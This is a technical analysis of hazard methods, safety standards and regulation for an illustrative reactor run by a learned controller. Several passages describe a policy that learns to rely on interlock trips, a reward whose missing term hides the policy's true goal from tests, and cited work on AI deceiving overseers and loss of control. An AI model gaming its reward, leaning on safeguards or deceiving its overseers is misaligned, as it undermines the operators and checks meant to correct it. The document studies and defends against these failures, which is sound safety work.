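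The UCA table for the illustrative reactor includes the operator taking over and handing back control, but it has no action for the learned controller to request help. Adding one to the diagram would be easy, but the request would have to come from the monitor's estimate of S, because a policy that cannot distinguish a safe tank from an overfilled one could not detect when it needed help.

The machine's power to take over from a person is more controversial. Mascherona and colleagues say the person is always the fallback at level 3, but they also list it as unsafe for the machine not to take over when the person is inactive or when only the machine can control the process safely. Both can be right in different situations, but somebody has to decide in advance which has priority. On the reactor, an operator who had stopped the feed because of a strange smell could look inactive to the software.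 If the operator seems inactive, it would be safer for the automatic response to keep the feed at zero and continue cooling than to return the reactor to the policy.

Mascherona and colleagues describe an incomplete handover at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in the United States in 2010. Staff did not properly complete a transfer of control-rod operation from automatic to manual. Reactor power rose too high within about 40 seconds, and coolant pressure also rose. No learned controller was involved. The account comes from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice, listed in the NRC's *Information Notices* (2011) as "Operator Performance Issues Involving Reactivity Management at Nuclear Power Plants". An STPA team would examine the operators' performance, but also how the equipment showed who had control.

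A similar mistake could occur on the illustrative reactor if an operator switches the feed valve to manual and believes the coolant valve has switched too. The operator lowers the feed to let the reactant run down. The policy still controls the coolant, and it may respond to the lower feed by cutting the cooling too soon (UCA-10). A single switch that transferred both valves, with a display showing what controls each one, would remove this particular cause.

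Mascherona and colleagues assume that AI is suitable for the job in principle, so they do not examine whether a particular policy would be good enough to share control. They publish only part of their list of unsafe behaviours and have not yet applied the method to a real plant. They suggest automated reactor start-up as a next case.

### Can an operator supervise a policy?

Adelard considers a "human in the loop", who approves all of the AI's decisions or only the most important ones, the most realistic arrangement for most nuclear uses, but says it may not suit systems that make rapid decisions. The illustrative learned controller acts every 10 seconds, so an operator approving every action would have to give 1,080 approvals in a three-hour feed. The operator could not consider each one properly and would in practice be "on the loop", Adelard's term for a supervisor who watches and intervenes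 when necessary.

Adelard distinguishes suspecting that something is wrong from finding an actual error. The Yokkaichi operators who telephoned about the AI's unfamiliar valve movements suspected a problem but had not found an error. Adelard wants operators to raise such concerns even when an investigation then finds no fault. A plant that discouraged these calls because most were unnecessary could miss one about a real fault.

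Too many warnings cause the opposite problem by giving the operator reason to ignore them. Suppose the reactor's monitor wrongly changes one command in 1,000 and warns the operator each time. Over 300 batches a year, the operator would get 324 needless warnings. If the policy also issues two dangerous commands a year and the monitor catches both, fewer than 1% of the warnings would be about a real danger. An operator who ignored every warning would almost always be right. This is one reason to set the rate of needless corrections during design, as Hobbs and colleagues recommend.

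The time available also varies greatly. If the temperature in the illustrative reactor rises by 0.2 °C per second and an alarm sounds at 95 °C, the operator has 75 seconds before the interlock trips. That may be too short to work out what the policy has been doing and take over both valves. The operator has much longer when the build-up is slow. In a badly stirred tank at 90 °C where hardly anything reacts, full feed takes about 48 minutes to reach the dangerous amount. But the temperature is normal during that time, and the main clue is that the jacket has little heat to remove.

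What the operator can see therefore matters as much as how alert the operator is. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) distinguishes explaining how automation works internally from explaining its purpose and the reasons for its conclusions. He expects little of the first from AI but thinks the second may be achievable. Showing the reactor operator S and its recent trend would probably help more than showing the network's weights. But if the display and the monitor used the same heat calculation, an error in it would make both wrong.

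Bye works at the Halden project in Norway, which studies people, technology and organisations in nuclear plants. He expects operators to move from controlling plants to monitoring them, and asks whether they will still be able to intervene after long periods without doing anything. Their skills may fade, and operators who have only monitored may never acquire them. He suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could give operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to keep them alert. On a real reactor, the bad advice would add a new source of unsafe actions. Simulator sessions could provide similar practice without that danger.

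Bye raises these questions but reports no experiment that answers them, and Mascherona and colleagues did not measure operators' performance either. A plant therefore cannot take from either paper the probability that an operator will notice a bad policy in time. A hazard analysis that relied on the operator to stop UCA-2 would need tests with the plant's own displays and staff, including batches in which the temperature stayed normal.

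*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) gives AI a more limited role. The system forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel, so that operators can act before the concentration reaches the level that triggers an emergency shutdown. The operators see a map of predicted concentrations with a range of uncertainty. A separate component monitors the AI and informs the operators, who can override the AI's output. The shutdown system uses conventional logic and works regardless of what the AI predicts.

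On experimental data from hydrogen releases in a rectangular channel, the forecasts had an average error of 0.052 grams per second for the leak rate and about 0.018 for the concentration. If the concentration is a fraction by volume, that error is 1.8 percentage points, nearly half of the 4% at which hydrogen becomes flammable in air. Operators would then need the uncertainty range shown on the display. These results measure the accuracy of the forecasts, not the decisions operators make with them.

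Flehmig and colleagues argue that faults in the AI's monitoring may cause unnecessary action but cannot compromise the shutdown system. That is an advantage over a policy that controls the valves. But in their design the AI and the shutdown system can use the same input data, so a hydrogen sensor that read too low could both reassure the operators and delay the automatic shutdown.

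## Do the categories hardware, software and human capture these hazards?

In their study of handovers, Mascherona and colleagues sorted the causes that lie with the machine into feedback, controller hardware and controller software, and listed those that lie with the person separately. They put gaps in the training data under software. Engineers commonly sort causes in roughly this way, and the category usually determines who deals with a cause and how. But when a reward leaves out unreacted reactant, it is not obvious whether the instrument technicians, the programmers or the people who train operators should deal with it.

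### A separate method for each category

The categories follow from what a plant consists of. In *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues describe advanced technological systems as a combination of hardware and software that a human operator often runs or supervises. Engineers deal differently with hardware, software and human failures.

Hardware wears out, corrodes, or is damaged by heat and radiation. A manufacturer with thousands of similar valves can count the failures and calculate a rate, even though nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper from the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) explains that this works because engineers know what each part should do and have measured how often it fails. Engineers usually protect against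 these failures by adding a spare. If each of two shut-off valves has a 1% chance of being stuck when a demand comes, and they stick independently, both are stuck in only 0.01% of demands.

Software doesn't wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the start and has the same effect whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers call this a systematic fault, as opposed to a random one. Every copy of the program has the fault, so a spare computer running the same program would have it too. Some systematic faults look random. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program use the same stored value at once and the result depends on which one reaches it first.

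Engineers therefore don't normally give software a failure rate. They specify what the program must do, review the design and code against the specification, and test the result, with more rigour where a failure would be more dangerous. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that in civil aviation, hardware must meet a numerical limit, such as one failure in 1,000 flight hours if the effects would be minor, whereas software must be developed to a set level of rigour.

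Analysts assess human error with human reliability analysis. They break a task into steps, estimate the chance of an error at each step, and adjust that estimate for "performance shaping factors" such as time pressure, training and the quality of the displays. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) cites several such methods, including CREAM and SPAR-H. As an illustration, the reactor's operator might have a 0.001 basic chance of resetting a trip without checking the tank. Multiplying by 10 for time pressure and by 3 for an unclear display gives 0.03.

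Researchers have also tried to predict how well operators understand the state of a plant. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses performance shaping factors to predict operators' scores on a situation-awareness questionnaire, with an average error of 13.8%. But those scores are subjective, so an operator who had never heard of accumulated reactant could feel fully aware of the tank's condition.

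The categories are less clearly separated than the methods. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* notes that ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, covers both random and systematic errors in hardware, but only systematic errors in software. For example, a valve made from the wrong steel has a systematic hardware fault that failure rates from properly made valves would not predict.

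Software faults also begin with people. The Idaho report by Shorthill and colleagues includes a method, BAHAMAS, which estimates a program's chance of failure from the likelihood of human error in each development task and the quality of the reviews that might catch it. An analyst could reasonably classify a coding error as software or human, depending on how far back they trace its cause.

### Filing a cause and finding it

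This flexibility lets analysts fit almost any cause into a category. "Human" alone could cover the whole list, because people designed, bought or operated everything on the reactor. It is harder to show that the method attached to a category would help analysts find the cause and treat it.

The table below applies both tests to ten scenarios from the illustrative reactor.

| Scenario | Likely category | What the usual method would do | Result |
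|---|---|---|---|
| The learned controller's temperature sensor drifts 3 °C high | Hardware | Calibration reveals the drift | Captured |
| A bit flips in the memory that holds the policy | Hardware | Error-correcting memory or a checksum detects the change | Captured |
| The program divides by the feed flow, which is zero after a trip | Software | A test with zero flow exposes the error | Captured |
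| An operator resets a trip while unreacted reactant is high | Human | Human reliability analysis estimates how often this happens and suggests training or a better display | Partly captured |
| Training included no tanks at 70 °C | Software | Tests pass, because no requirement mentions cold tanks | Filed but missed |
| The reward omits unreacted reactant | Software or human | A review confirms that the code matches the written reward | Filed but missed |
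| The simulator assumes perfect stirring | Software | Tests confirm that the simulator solves its equations correctly | Filed but missed |
| Chemists switch to a catalyst that is half as active | Human, at a stretch | Human reliability analysis looks for a mistake, but the chemists followed their procedure | Interaction between the chemists' decision, the policy and the tank |
| The policy has learned to rely on trips | Software, at a stretch | A test of the interlock finds nothing wrong, and tests of the policy with the interlock present end safely | Interaction between policy and interlock |
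| Fast feeding brings the tank to 110 °C with X = 0.30 | None | Every component passes its own test | Interaction between policy, tank and interlock |

The hardware method works best on the memory fault. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (2021) distinguishes transient faults, which cause temporary errors, from permanent ones, which usually require a replacement part. The effect of one flipped bit depends on its position. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than one ten-millionth, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A checksum detects either change, so engineers don't need to know which weights matter.

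The sensor drift is a little harder to handle as a hardware hazard. A technician can measure a 3 °C error, but whether that error is acceptable depends on how much reactant the policy lets build up when it holds the tank at 87 °C. Somebody has to test the policy to find the largest acceptable error before a technician can apply the hardware method.

Dividing by zero can produce the value "not a number". A check that rejects feed commands above a limit may let this value through, because comparing it with any limit returns "false". Khlaaf cites a similar error in self-driving software that caused uncontrolled acceleration. Ordinary software testing is well suited to finding such errors, and a learned controller's program needs it as much as any other.

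A good human reliability analysis of the early reset would show that the operator has no display of unreacted reactant, but it might leave out the feed rate that the policy was requesting while the valve was closed. The same reset could be harmless if that rate were zero and dangerous if it were high.

In the next three rows, the mistake is in the specification. Software checks mostly compare a program with its specification, so they pass if the specification is wrong or omits the dangerous case.

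In the last three rows, no single part is at fault. The catalyst could meet its purchase specification while the policy behaved as it did the day before. A management-of-change procedure, in which staff review a modification before making it, could catch the problem, but only if somebody had listed the learned controller among the things a new catalyst affects.

The table can't show what proportion of real hazards the categories would miss. Most of these scenarios came from a control-structure analysis, which tends to find interactions. A list from maintenance records would probably contain many more stuck valves.

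### Are training gaps ordinary specification errors?

The three "filed but missed" results are open to challenge. Someone specified what the simulator should include and what the reward should count, and got it wrong. Safety engineers have dealt with wrong specifications for decades, so perhaps they need to apply the software method more thoroughly rather than replace it.

*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) makes a version of this argument from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. The standard generally assumes that software faults are systematic, which would make the faults of a learned model systematic too. The paper compares a biased dataset to a classical software bug because both result from an imperfect design process. It acknowledges that the standard is not explicit about machine learning.

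*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) accepts that a fault in the training set, learning algorithm or network layout is a new kind of fault, and recommends new tools to find them. But these faults all have the same effect, a wrong output for some input, and most conventional software fails that way too, so the paper concludes that the existing failure analysis still applies. That conclusion is correct but of limited use, since "wrong output" was also the FMEA entry that helped so little with the reactor's feed rate.

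A fixed policy behaves like software with a systematic fault. Pai explains that a trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input, so it is always right or always wrong about that input. A second copy of the reactor's policy would therefore be useless as a backup, because it would overfill the same tank. Engineers could train a second policy with different random numbers, but if they used the same simulator, both policies would have learned in a simulated tank with perfect stirring.

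The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, by contrast, says that all machine-learning models are stochastic and have random errors as well as systematic ones, and Khlaaf calls their behaviour non-deterministic. Much of this disagreement is about where the randomness comes from. Training uses random numbers, and Hamilton and colleagues found that changing these alone could make one policy depend on its monitor more than another. The plant also supplies unpredictable inputs, and some systems, such as most chatbots, choose their outputs partly at random. None of this would make an installed valve controller respond differently to identical readings if its weights and its rule for choosing commands are fixed.

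The best evidence for keeping the software category is that engineers can already check for all three missed causes. Tracing hazards to the reward, counting training examples and using a second simulator are reviews or tests much like those for conventional software. A plant's software procedure could require training to cover tanks from 60 °C to 90 °C, and an ordinary audit would then show that the cold tanks were missing.

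But somebody first has to know that cold tanks matter. In the reactor example, that knowledge came from the context table. The software method can enforce a requirement about cold tanks once it exists, but it gives programmers no particular reason to think of one.

### Correct code and a wrong policy

Khlaaf objects to treating learned models as ordinary software mainly because software methods depend on engineers determining what a system does through its design. The design of a learned model determines only how it learns, not what it learns. A reviewer could check every line of the reactor's training program and still not know how fast the policy would feed a tank at 70 °C.

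Shorthill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering the network itself. Engineers can retrain the same network for a different task without changing its layout, so its function comes mainly from the training data. In practice, their report treats software and learned models as different problems, even though both run on computers, and gives BAHAMAS for software and DARE for learned models.

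According to Khlaaf, many techniques that build confidence in software do not transfer to learned models, including comprehensive testing, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) and static analysis (examining code without running it). Whether comprehensive testing transfers depends on how many inputs the policy uses. If the illustrative policy used only the current temperature, feed flow and coolant flow, engineers could try 100 values of each, and a computer could run the million combinations quickly. If it also used the previous nine readings of each, there would be 30 inputs and 10⁶⁰ combinations, too many to test.

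Even the million-case test would show what the policy does but not whether its outputs are correct, because nobody has specified the correct output for each combination.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) attributes the difficulty to learning from a finite set of examples. It argues that this kind of development cannot directly meet the requirements of functional-safety standards, although engineers can still use conventional methods to develop the code that runs the model. Those methods would cover the division by zero on the reactor but not the missing cold tanks.

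The lack of a specification is a strong objection for the policy's behaviour as a whole, but a weaker one for safety. Nobody can write down the best feed rate for every possible tank. But the constraint that engineers derived from UCA-2 using STPA, not to feed while unreacted reactant is high, is a good requirement that they can test in a simulator. The software category therefore works better for a learned controller if engineers have already derived the safety constraints by another method.

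### A failure rate that changes with the catalyst

Engineers might instead borrow the hardware method and give the policy a failure rate. Pai shows how to define one for a model whose errors are all systematic:

probability of failure = sum of Pr(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong

where Pr(x) is how often input x occurs. All the randomness is in the inputs.

Suppose the illustrative policy handles normal catalyst safely but overfills the tank in every batch with weak catalyst. If one supplier's catalyst is weak in one batch out of 1,000, the policy fails in 0.1% of batches, or about once every three years at 300 batches a year. If a second supplier's catalyst is weak in one batch out of 20, the same policy fails in 5% of batches, or 15 times a year. A failure rate measured accurately with the first supplier's catalyst would therefore not predict the failure rate with the second's.

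Pai thinks that learned components need numerical targets as well as rigorous development, and expects aviation rules to require both. His example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The warning may fail at most once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree from earlier work allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight to missed signs, and Pai halves this to allow for an average of two signs and four hours per flight. He then uses the remaining budget to derive requirements for the neural network, including how many of 12 successive images it must detect a sign in before the system confirms it.

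This would be harder to do for the reactor. The locations of airport signs don't depend on what the network detects, so engineers can study how often aircraft encounter them and under what conditions. But the reactor's policy helps determine its own inputs. If it feeds quickly early in the batch, the tanks will be fuller later than they would be under a cautious policy, so Pr(x) changes with each new policy.

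*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) is more optimistic about failure probabilities. It proposes putting an upper bound on a model's error rate into the safety calculation, which is more cautious than using the measured rate, and adding the chance that the computer itself fails. It also suggests an analogy with hardware whose failure rate varies with temperature. For a valve, tests at a few temperatures may be enough to estimate the rates in between. A policy's failure rate doesn't follow a comparable curve as catalyst activity changes, and a small change in activity could take it from almost zero to almost one.

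The same caution applies to very good test results. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* reports that the nuclear reactor controller trained on 10,000 examples had 89 severe failures, in which the final power missed its target by more than 10%. The version trained on 100,000 examples had none. The paper limits this result to the "sampled distribution", the range of conditions from which the researchers drew their scenarios. A plant could not assume that the controller would also avoid severe failures with worn equipment that the sample left out.

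### An AI that controls and needs controlling

The categories hardware, software and human describe what a component is made of but leave out what it does in the plant. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI can be both a controller and a controlled process. A learned controller has both roles at once. The illustrative policy controls the tank, while the engineers who train it and the operator who can override it are supposed to control the policy.

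When the policy is the controller, analysts need to know what its process model contains about the tank. When the policy is the controlled process, they need to know what the engineers and operators believe about it, because their process models can be wrong too.

One of Barrett and colleagues' loss scenarios closely fits the missing reward term. The people in charge think they have trained an AI to pursue one goal, but the reward describes a slightly different goal, and they can't tell the two apart by testing. On the reactor, the engineers might believe that the policy keeps unreacted reactant low, when it has learned to keep the temperature near 90 °C. With fresh catalyst and good stirring, the same behaviour achieves both, so every test would support the engineers' belief.

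In another scenario, operating conditions change and the people monitoring the AI do not notice. After the catalyst change, the operator would still think of the policy as the one that ran safely last month. An analyst using only the three categories might record this as an operator error, and the plant might respond with more operator training. An analyst using the control structure would more likely identify missing feedback, since no instrument or message told the operator that the policy was now outside its training conditions.

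Barrett and colleagues, of the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, are mainly concerned with people losing control of advanced AI systems, so some of their scenarios involve an AI that deceives its overseers or pursues its own goals. Those scenarios have little to do with a network that sets two valves. Their analysis also covers only half of the reactor's problem. They analyze how people control a process that contains AI during operation, and explicitly exclude automated AI controllers, design and development. Analysts would need a UCA table like the reactor's for the loop between the policy and the tank.

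Barrett and colleagues say that most loss scenarios involve several components or the interactions between them. This supports the last three rows of the reactor table, but they observed it while building their framework and did not count accidents. They tried the framework, without an independent team, on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to apply.

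### Three ways to change the analysis

Engineers could widen the software category to include data and training, add a fourth category for the learned model, or organise the analysis by control structure and use categories only to label causes. A literature search found no study that tried all three on one plant. Barrett and colleagues say they did not compare their framework with others. Qi and colleagues came closest, comparing STPA with DeepSTPA on a car's emergency braking, using criteria adapted from an earlier comparison of hazard analysis methods for such brakes. The assessment below is therefore a judgement based on the ten scenarios.

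Widening the software category is the smallest change. Khlaaf recommends extending software assurance to data lineage, the record of where data came from and what people did to it. The reactor's policy learned in a simulator, so its record would cover the simulator's assumptions, the terms of the reward and the range of starting conditions. A chemist reviewing that record might well object to the assumption of perfect stirring.

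Khlaaf also proposes writing down an operational design domain, a description of the conditions designers built the system for. The idea comes from self-driving cars. If the reactor's description included a range of catalyst activity, a catalyst half as active would visibly fall outside it, and operators would have a reason to stop and retest.

This approach would probably miss the combination of fast feeding and a late trip. The interlock is safe only if X stays below about 0.13 at 110 °C. That assumption is in the interlock's design file, and a better record of the policy's training wouldn't link it to the policy. A record also doesn't show what nobody thought to include. Khlaaf says this kind of rigour is meant to reduce risk, not identify it, and names STPA among the additional techniques needed for interactions. The paper discusses language models more than controllers and does not estimate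 how likely a hazard is.

A fourth category would give the learned model its own specialists and methods, such as perturbation tests. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) comes close to this. It leaves faults in the computer and its software to existing standards such as IEC 61508, and analyses the model's own errors separately. Qi and colleagues list hardware and software as the causes that STPA identifies, and explicitly add "ML Model" for DeepSTPA.

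The new category also has unclear boundaries. Qi and colleagues classify an incomplete reward as a human error by the developers, so even their scheme does not assign every learning problem to the model. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* describes a neuron randomly changing its connection as a fault that only seems specific to machine learning. On the reactor, a flipped bit in the policy's memory could be assigned to either the machine-learning specialist or the hardware engineer, and each might assume the other had dealt with it.

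Adding a fourth category also doesn't help with causes that span more than one category. The specialist could find that the policy feeds quickly but keeps the temperature within limits, and the interlock engineer could find that the valve closes in 20 seconds. Both reports would be correct, but the tank could still reach 155 °C.

When the analysis is organised by control structure, analysts find the unsafe control actions, list the causes of each, and then use the categories to choose a treatment, instead of starting with them. This illustrative table shows these steps for UCA-2, in which the learned controller feeds while unreacted reactant is high.

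| Cause of UCA-2 | Label | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The feed meter reads low, so more reactant enters than the policy requests | Hardware | Calibration or a second meter |
| The program swaps two of the policy's inputs | Software | Code review and testing |
| The reward omits unreacted reactant | Training | Trace every hazard to a term in the reward |
| Chemists change the catalyst without telling the engineers | Missing feedback | Require notice and a new test before the change |
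| The operator leaves the policy in charge because the temperature looks normal | Human and display | Show the operator S, the temperature the tank would reach without cooling |

A dispute over a label matters less in this approach, because the cause is already listed under the action it could produce. Fast feeding with a late trip is also covered, as UCA-14, in which the interlock closes the feed after the amount of unreacted reactant has become high. This approach is the best of the three for the reactor, although scenarios drawn mostly from STPA were likely to favour it.

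An analyst who drew only the plant in operation could still overlook a policy that relies on trips, because the policy learned to do so in a simulator that the diagram leaves out. The diagram needs to include the training process too, as Rismani and colleagues' diagram does for the insulin pump. Leveson and Thomas's list of causes includes failure of the controller's hardware, but an FMEA would separate that into flipped bits, failed power supplies and overheated processors, and give each a rate. Without those rates, the owners could not decide whether they need a second valve. HAZCADS is one way to put unsafe control actions and hardware failures in the same fault tree, though it doesn't assign them probabilities.

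## What do standards and regulators ask for, and what happens after retraining?

Functional-safety standards classify learned components mainly by their position in the plant. Few clauses apply to the policy on the illustrative reactor if it sets the feed and coolant alongside the interlock. Nearly all of the clauses would apply to a similar network if engineers used it to replace the interlock's 110 °C limit.

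### Beside the interlock or inside it

IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, covers the SIS. Engineers usually apply it in a way that lets a plant build its process control system to ordinary industrial quality, as long as faults in that system cannot disable the interlock. For the reactor, this means checking what the policy's computer shares with the interlock, such as sensors, power supplies and network connections, and whether it can change the 110 °C limit. If one computer ran both the policy and the trip logic, everything on it that could affect the trip would count as part of the SIS.

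In addition to separate wiring, IEC 61511 expects plants to compare the rate of demands on an interlock in operation with the rate they assumed when they chose its SIL. A learned controller that raised demands on the reactor's interlock from 0.1 to 2 a year would fail that comparison without affecting any safety equipment.

For a network inside the protective function, engineers often cite a table that grades design techniques in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general functional-safety standard. One entry is "artificial intelligence – fault correction", meaning software that works out its own response to a fault. Engineers usually cite the entry as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4, though a team could still use the technique at those levels if it justified the choice. The entry doesn't cover a policy in the process control system, and it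 may not cover a network that predicts a runaway reaction, because that network is not obviously correcting a fault.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) reports that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

### The scheme in TR 5469

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The illustrative reactor is an example of the second case.

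The scheme combines a technology class with a usage level, which depends on how the AI could influence a safety function. Engineers usually summarise the usage levels as A to D. Level A is AI inside the safety-related system, and level B is AI used only to develop it. Level C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D is AI kept far enough apart to have no effect. The reactor's policy fits level C better than level D, even though it has its own computer and sensor, because it changes how often the interlock must act and how much reactant is in the tank when it does.

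Software belongs to technology class I if engineers can show that it meets existing standards. It belongs to class II if they cannot fully show this but can identify other methods that give the software the properties it needs, and to class III if they can do neither.

For software that cannot comply directly, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages, which Egawa and Mariani (2022) describe in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* as acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. For each stage, the team chooses desirable properties, such as robustness, then methods for achieving them and criteria for accepting the result. If a network replaced the reactor's 110 °C limit, a criterion for the data might be a minimum number of simulated runaways that start in cold tanks, and one for the outputs might be a maximum rate of missed trips.

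KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by two German occupational-safety experts, criticised both parts of the scheme while it was still a draft. The usage levels do not depend on how dangerous the whole system is, so a network in a small heater and one in a large reactor could receive the same level. The classes depend on compliance with standards that do not yet address AI, rather than on features of the technology. The second criticism matters more for the reactor, because designers of a "class III" policy know that they lack a method but cannot tell from the class whether the difficulty is an unmeasured quantity or a poor simulator.

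The architectural measures in TR 5469 are more practical. Egawa and Mariani explain when each one applies:

- A backup function is a safe but less efficient alternative that uses no AI. It can be as simple as doing nothing. The design also needs a way to detect when to switch to it.
- Supervision with constraints restricts the AI to actions known to be safe.
- Redundancy uses several learned components and combines their outputs, for example by voting. Designers need it when they have no safe alternative and do not know any safe limits.

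The reactor can use the first two. Its backup could be zero feed or the slow written recipe. The monitor that limits S, the temperature the tank would reach without cooling, is a form of supervision.

Redundancy would be a poor substitute. Suppose three networks each miss 1% of runaways, and the valve closes when at least two detect one. If their misses are independent, the vote misses about 0.03% of runaways. But if half of each network's misses come from the same simulator error, the vote misses at least 0.5%. Egawa and Mariani recommend using different teams, training data, sensors and problem statements for each network. That would reduce the shared errors, but the plant would have to estimate how many remained.

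### A new edition and an unfinished specification

The general standard, IEC 61508, is also changing. Its third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), replaces the 2010 edition. IEC lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on Part 1 (general requirements) and Part 3 (software requirements). The new Part 1 uses technology classes to clarify how its scope relates to AI, but mostly refers readers elsewhere for guidance.

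BSI, the British standards body, has published a more detailed scope from a draft of Part 1. The draft standard applies to class I software, applies to class II software only in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, and excludes class III software. According to a note, a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. This matters to buyers because a supplier could truthfully offer a SIL 2 computer running a class III network, even though the rating would cover only failures of the computer and not the network's mistakes.

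TS 22440 is the planned successor to TR 5469. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside functional-safety standards. The other parts contain guidance and examples. TS 22440 covers the same uses of AI as TR 5469, including conventional protection for a system that uses AI. ISO/IEC listed the part with examples as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A new edition of IEC 61508 could therefore appear before the document it relies on for class II software is finished. In the meantime, a team that wants a learned component inside an interlock has no settled requirements to meet.

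### What nuclear regulators have published

In September 2024 the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear use, which offers considerations but sets no rules. In a passage that Adelard quotes, the regulators warn that people may second-guess everything an AI does, or trust it so completely that they no longer act as a backup. They suggest conventional software or better training and procedures as guardrails, and alarms for doubtful performance. They also want nuclear plant operators to guard against complacency throughout the system's life. On the reactor, that would include the uneventful years after a successful start.

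Adelard recommends to the British regulator that the whole system be analysed before the AI component. The system includes the people, sensors and connected computers, as well as the training data and the design work. Adelard recommends this order because it thinks AI components cannot feasibly match the reliability of conventional software at present, except in the simplest applications. The case for using an AI component must therefore depend mainly on the rest of the system. The illustrative analysis followed this order, covering losses, hazards and UCAs before the policy.

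Adelard describes three arguments a plant could make for a given hazard: the system can tolerate any failure of the AI, other parts of the system prevent the harm, or the AI reduces larger risks than it adds. To use the third argument for the reactor, the plant would need evidence that the policy prevents accidents, and savings in steam or time would not count towards safety.

British nuclear practice requires a plant to justify a computer-based system both by showing good practice at every stage of production and by having independent people assess the result. Adelard finds problems with applying each requirement to AI. Good practice for AI is still changing, and following it does less to prevent mistakes because nobody can trace a design decision into the trained weights. Independent assessors can examine the surrounding program, but they can often only test the network itself as a black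 box.

Adelard also recommends that any assurance framework begin with systems of limited autonomy and leave full autonomy until later. Its four proposed levels are information, advice, limited control and full autonomy, similar to those in the NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI. Limited control covers simple decisions, such as moving one valve or changing a setting within a fixed range. The reactor's policy moves two valves that affect each other, so it is near the upper end of that level. A controller with 13 valves, like the one on ENEOS's crude unit, would be closer to full autonomy.

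### UCA-2, from constraint to operating limit

Whichever document applies, an assessor will want to trace each hazard to the evidence that the plant controls it. UCA-2 illustrates how far an assessor can do this. Its constraint is that the learned controller must not feed reactant while the amount of unreacted reactant is high.

A test needs a number, and the monitor's limit on S, 124 °C, can supply it. According to Adelard, an AI component will fail any requirement written as an absolute, so a useful one states the conditions it covers and the performance that is acceptable. An illustrative version would be:

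*With catalyst activity of at least 70% of normal and stirrer speed of at least 80%, the learned controller must keep S below 124 °C while the feed is open, in at least 999 batches out of 1,000.*

By the zero-failure calculation, 2,995 simulated batches without a violation would support this at 95% confidence. The engineers should run a separate set of 2,995 with activity at 70% and stirring at 80%, because a set that included easier batches could understate the failure rate in the hardest conditions.

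Passing would not be enough, because one overfilled tank in 1,000 batches is still 0.3 a year. If one in 20 of those overfills caused an accident, the reactor would have 0.015 accidents a year, fifteen times the owners' target of one in 1,000 years. Engineers can claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a monitor in the ordinary control system, which would not meet the target. The monitor would need a PFD of about 0.067 or lower, which falls within SIL 1. Engineers would have to build it as a safety function under IEC 61511, with its own sensors and no learned parts.

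The record for the monitor can be complete. An assessor can trace the requirement to close the feed at 124 °C to the line of code that implements it, and then to a test in which a technician supplies false readings and watches the valve. The record for the policy links the requirement directly to the test results, because no identifiable part of the network implements the requirement.

The last step is to set limits that the plant's staff can apply. The laboratory measures the activity of each catalyst delivery, and if it is below 70% of normal, the operators use the written recipe for batches made with that delivery. They also use the written recipe if the stirrer cannot reach 80% of its normal speed.

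### Retraining the policy

Suppose the engineers retrain the policy after two years because scale buildup has made the cooling jacket less efficient. The table shows what happens to the record for UCA-2.

| Part of the analysis | Content | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and hazard | Injury or damage from a high amount of unreacted reactant (H-2) | Keep |
| Unsafe control action | The learned controller feeds while unreacted reactant is high | Keep |
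| Constraint and requirement | S stays below 124 °C under the stated conditions | Keep, unless the conditions change |
| Loss scenarios | Reasons the policy might overfill the tank | Redo |
| Test evidence | 2,995 simulated batches in each set | Repeat in full |
| Demand rate | How often the interlock must act | Estimate again |
| Operating limit | Minimum catalyst activity and stirrer speed | Confirm with the new results |

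The first rows and most of the other UCAs still apply after retraining because they never depended on how the controller works. The exceptions arise when retraining changes what the policy can do. If the new version also controlled the stirrer, the team would need a new row in the UCA table for stopping the stirrer while the feed continues. If it ran the tank at 100 °C to save time, the context table would need new temperature ranges.

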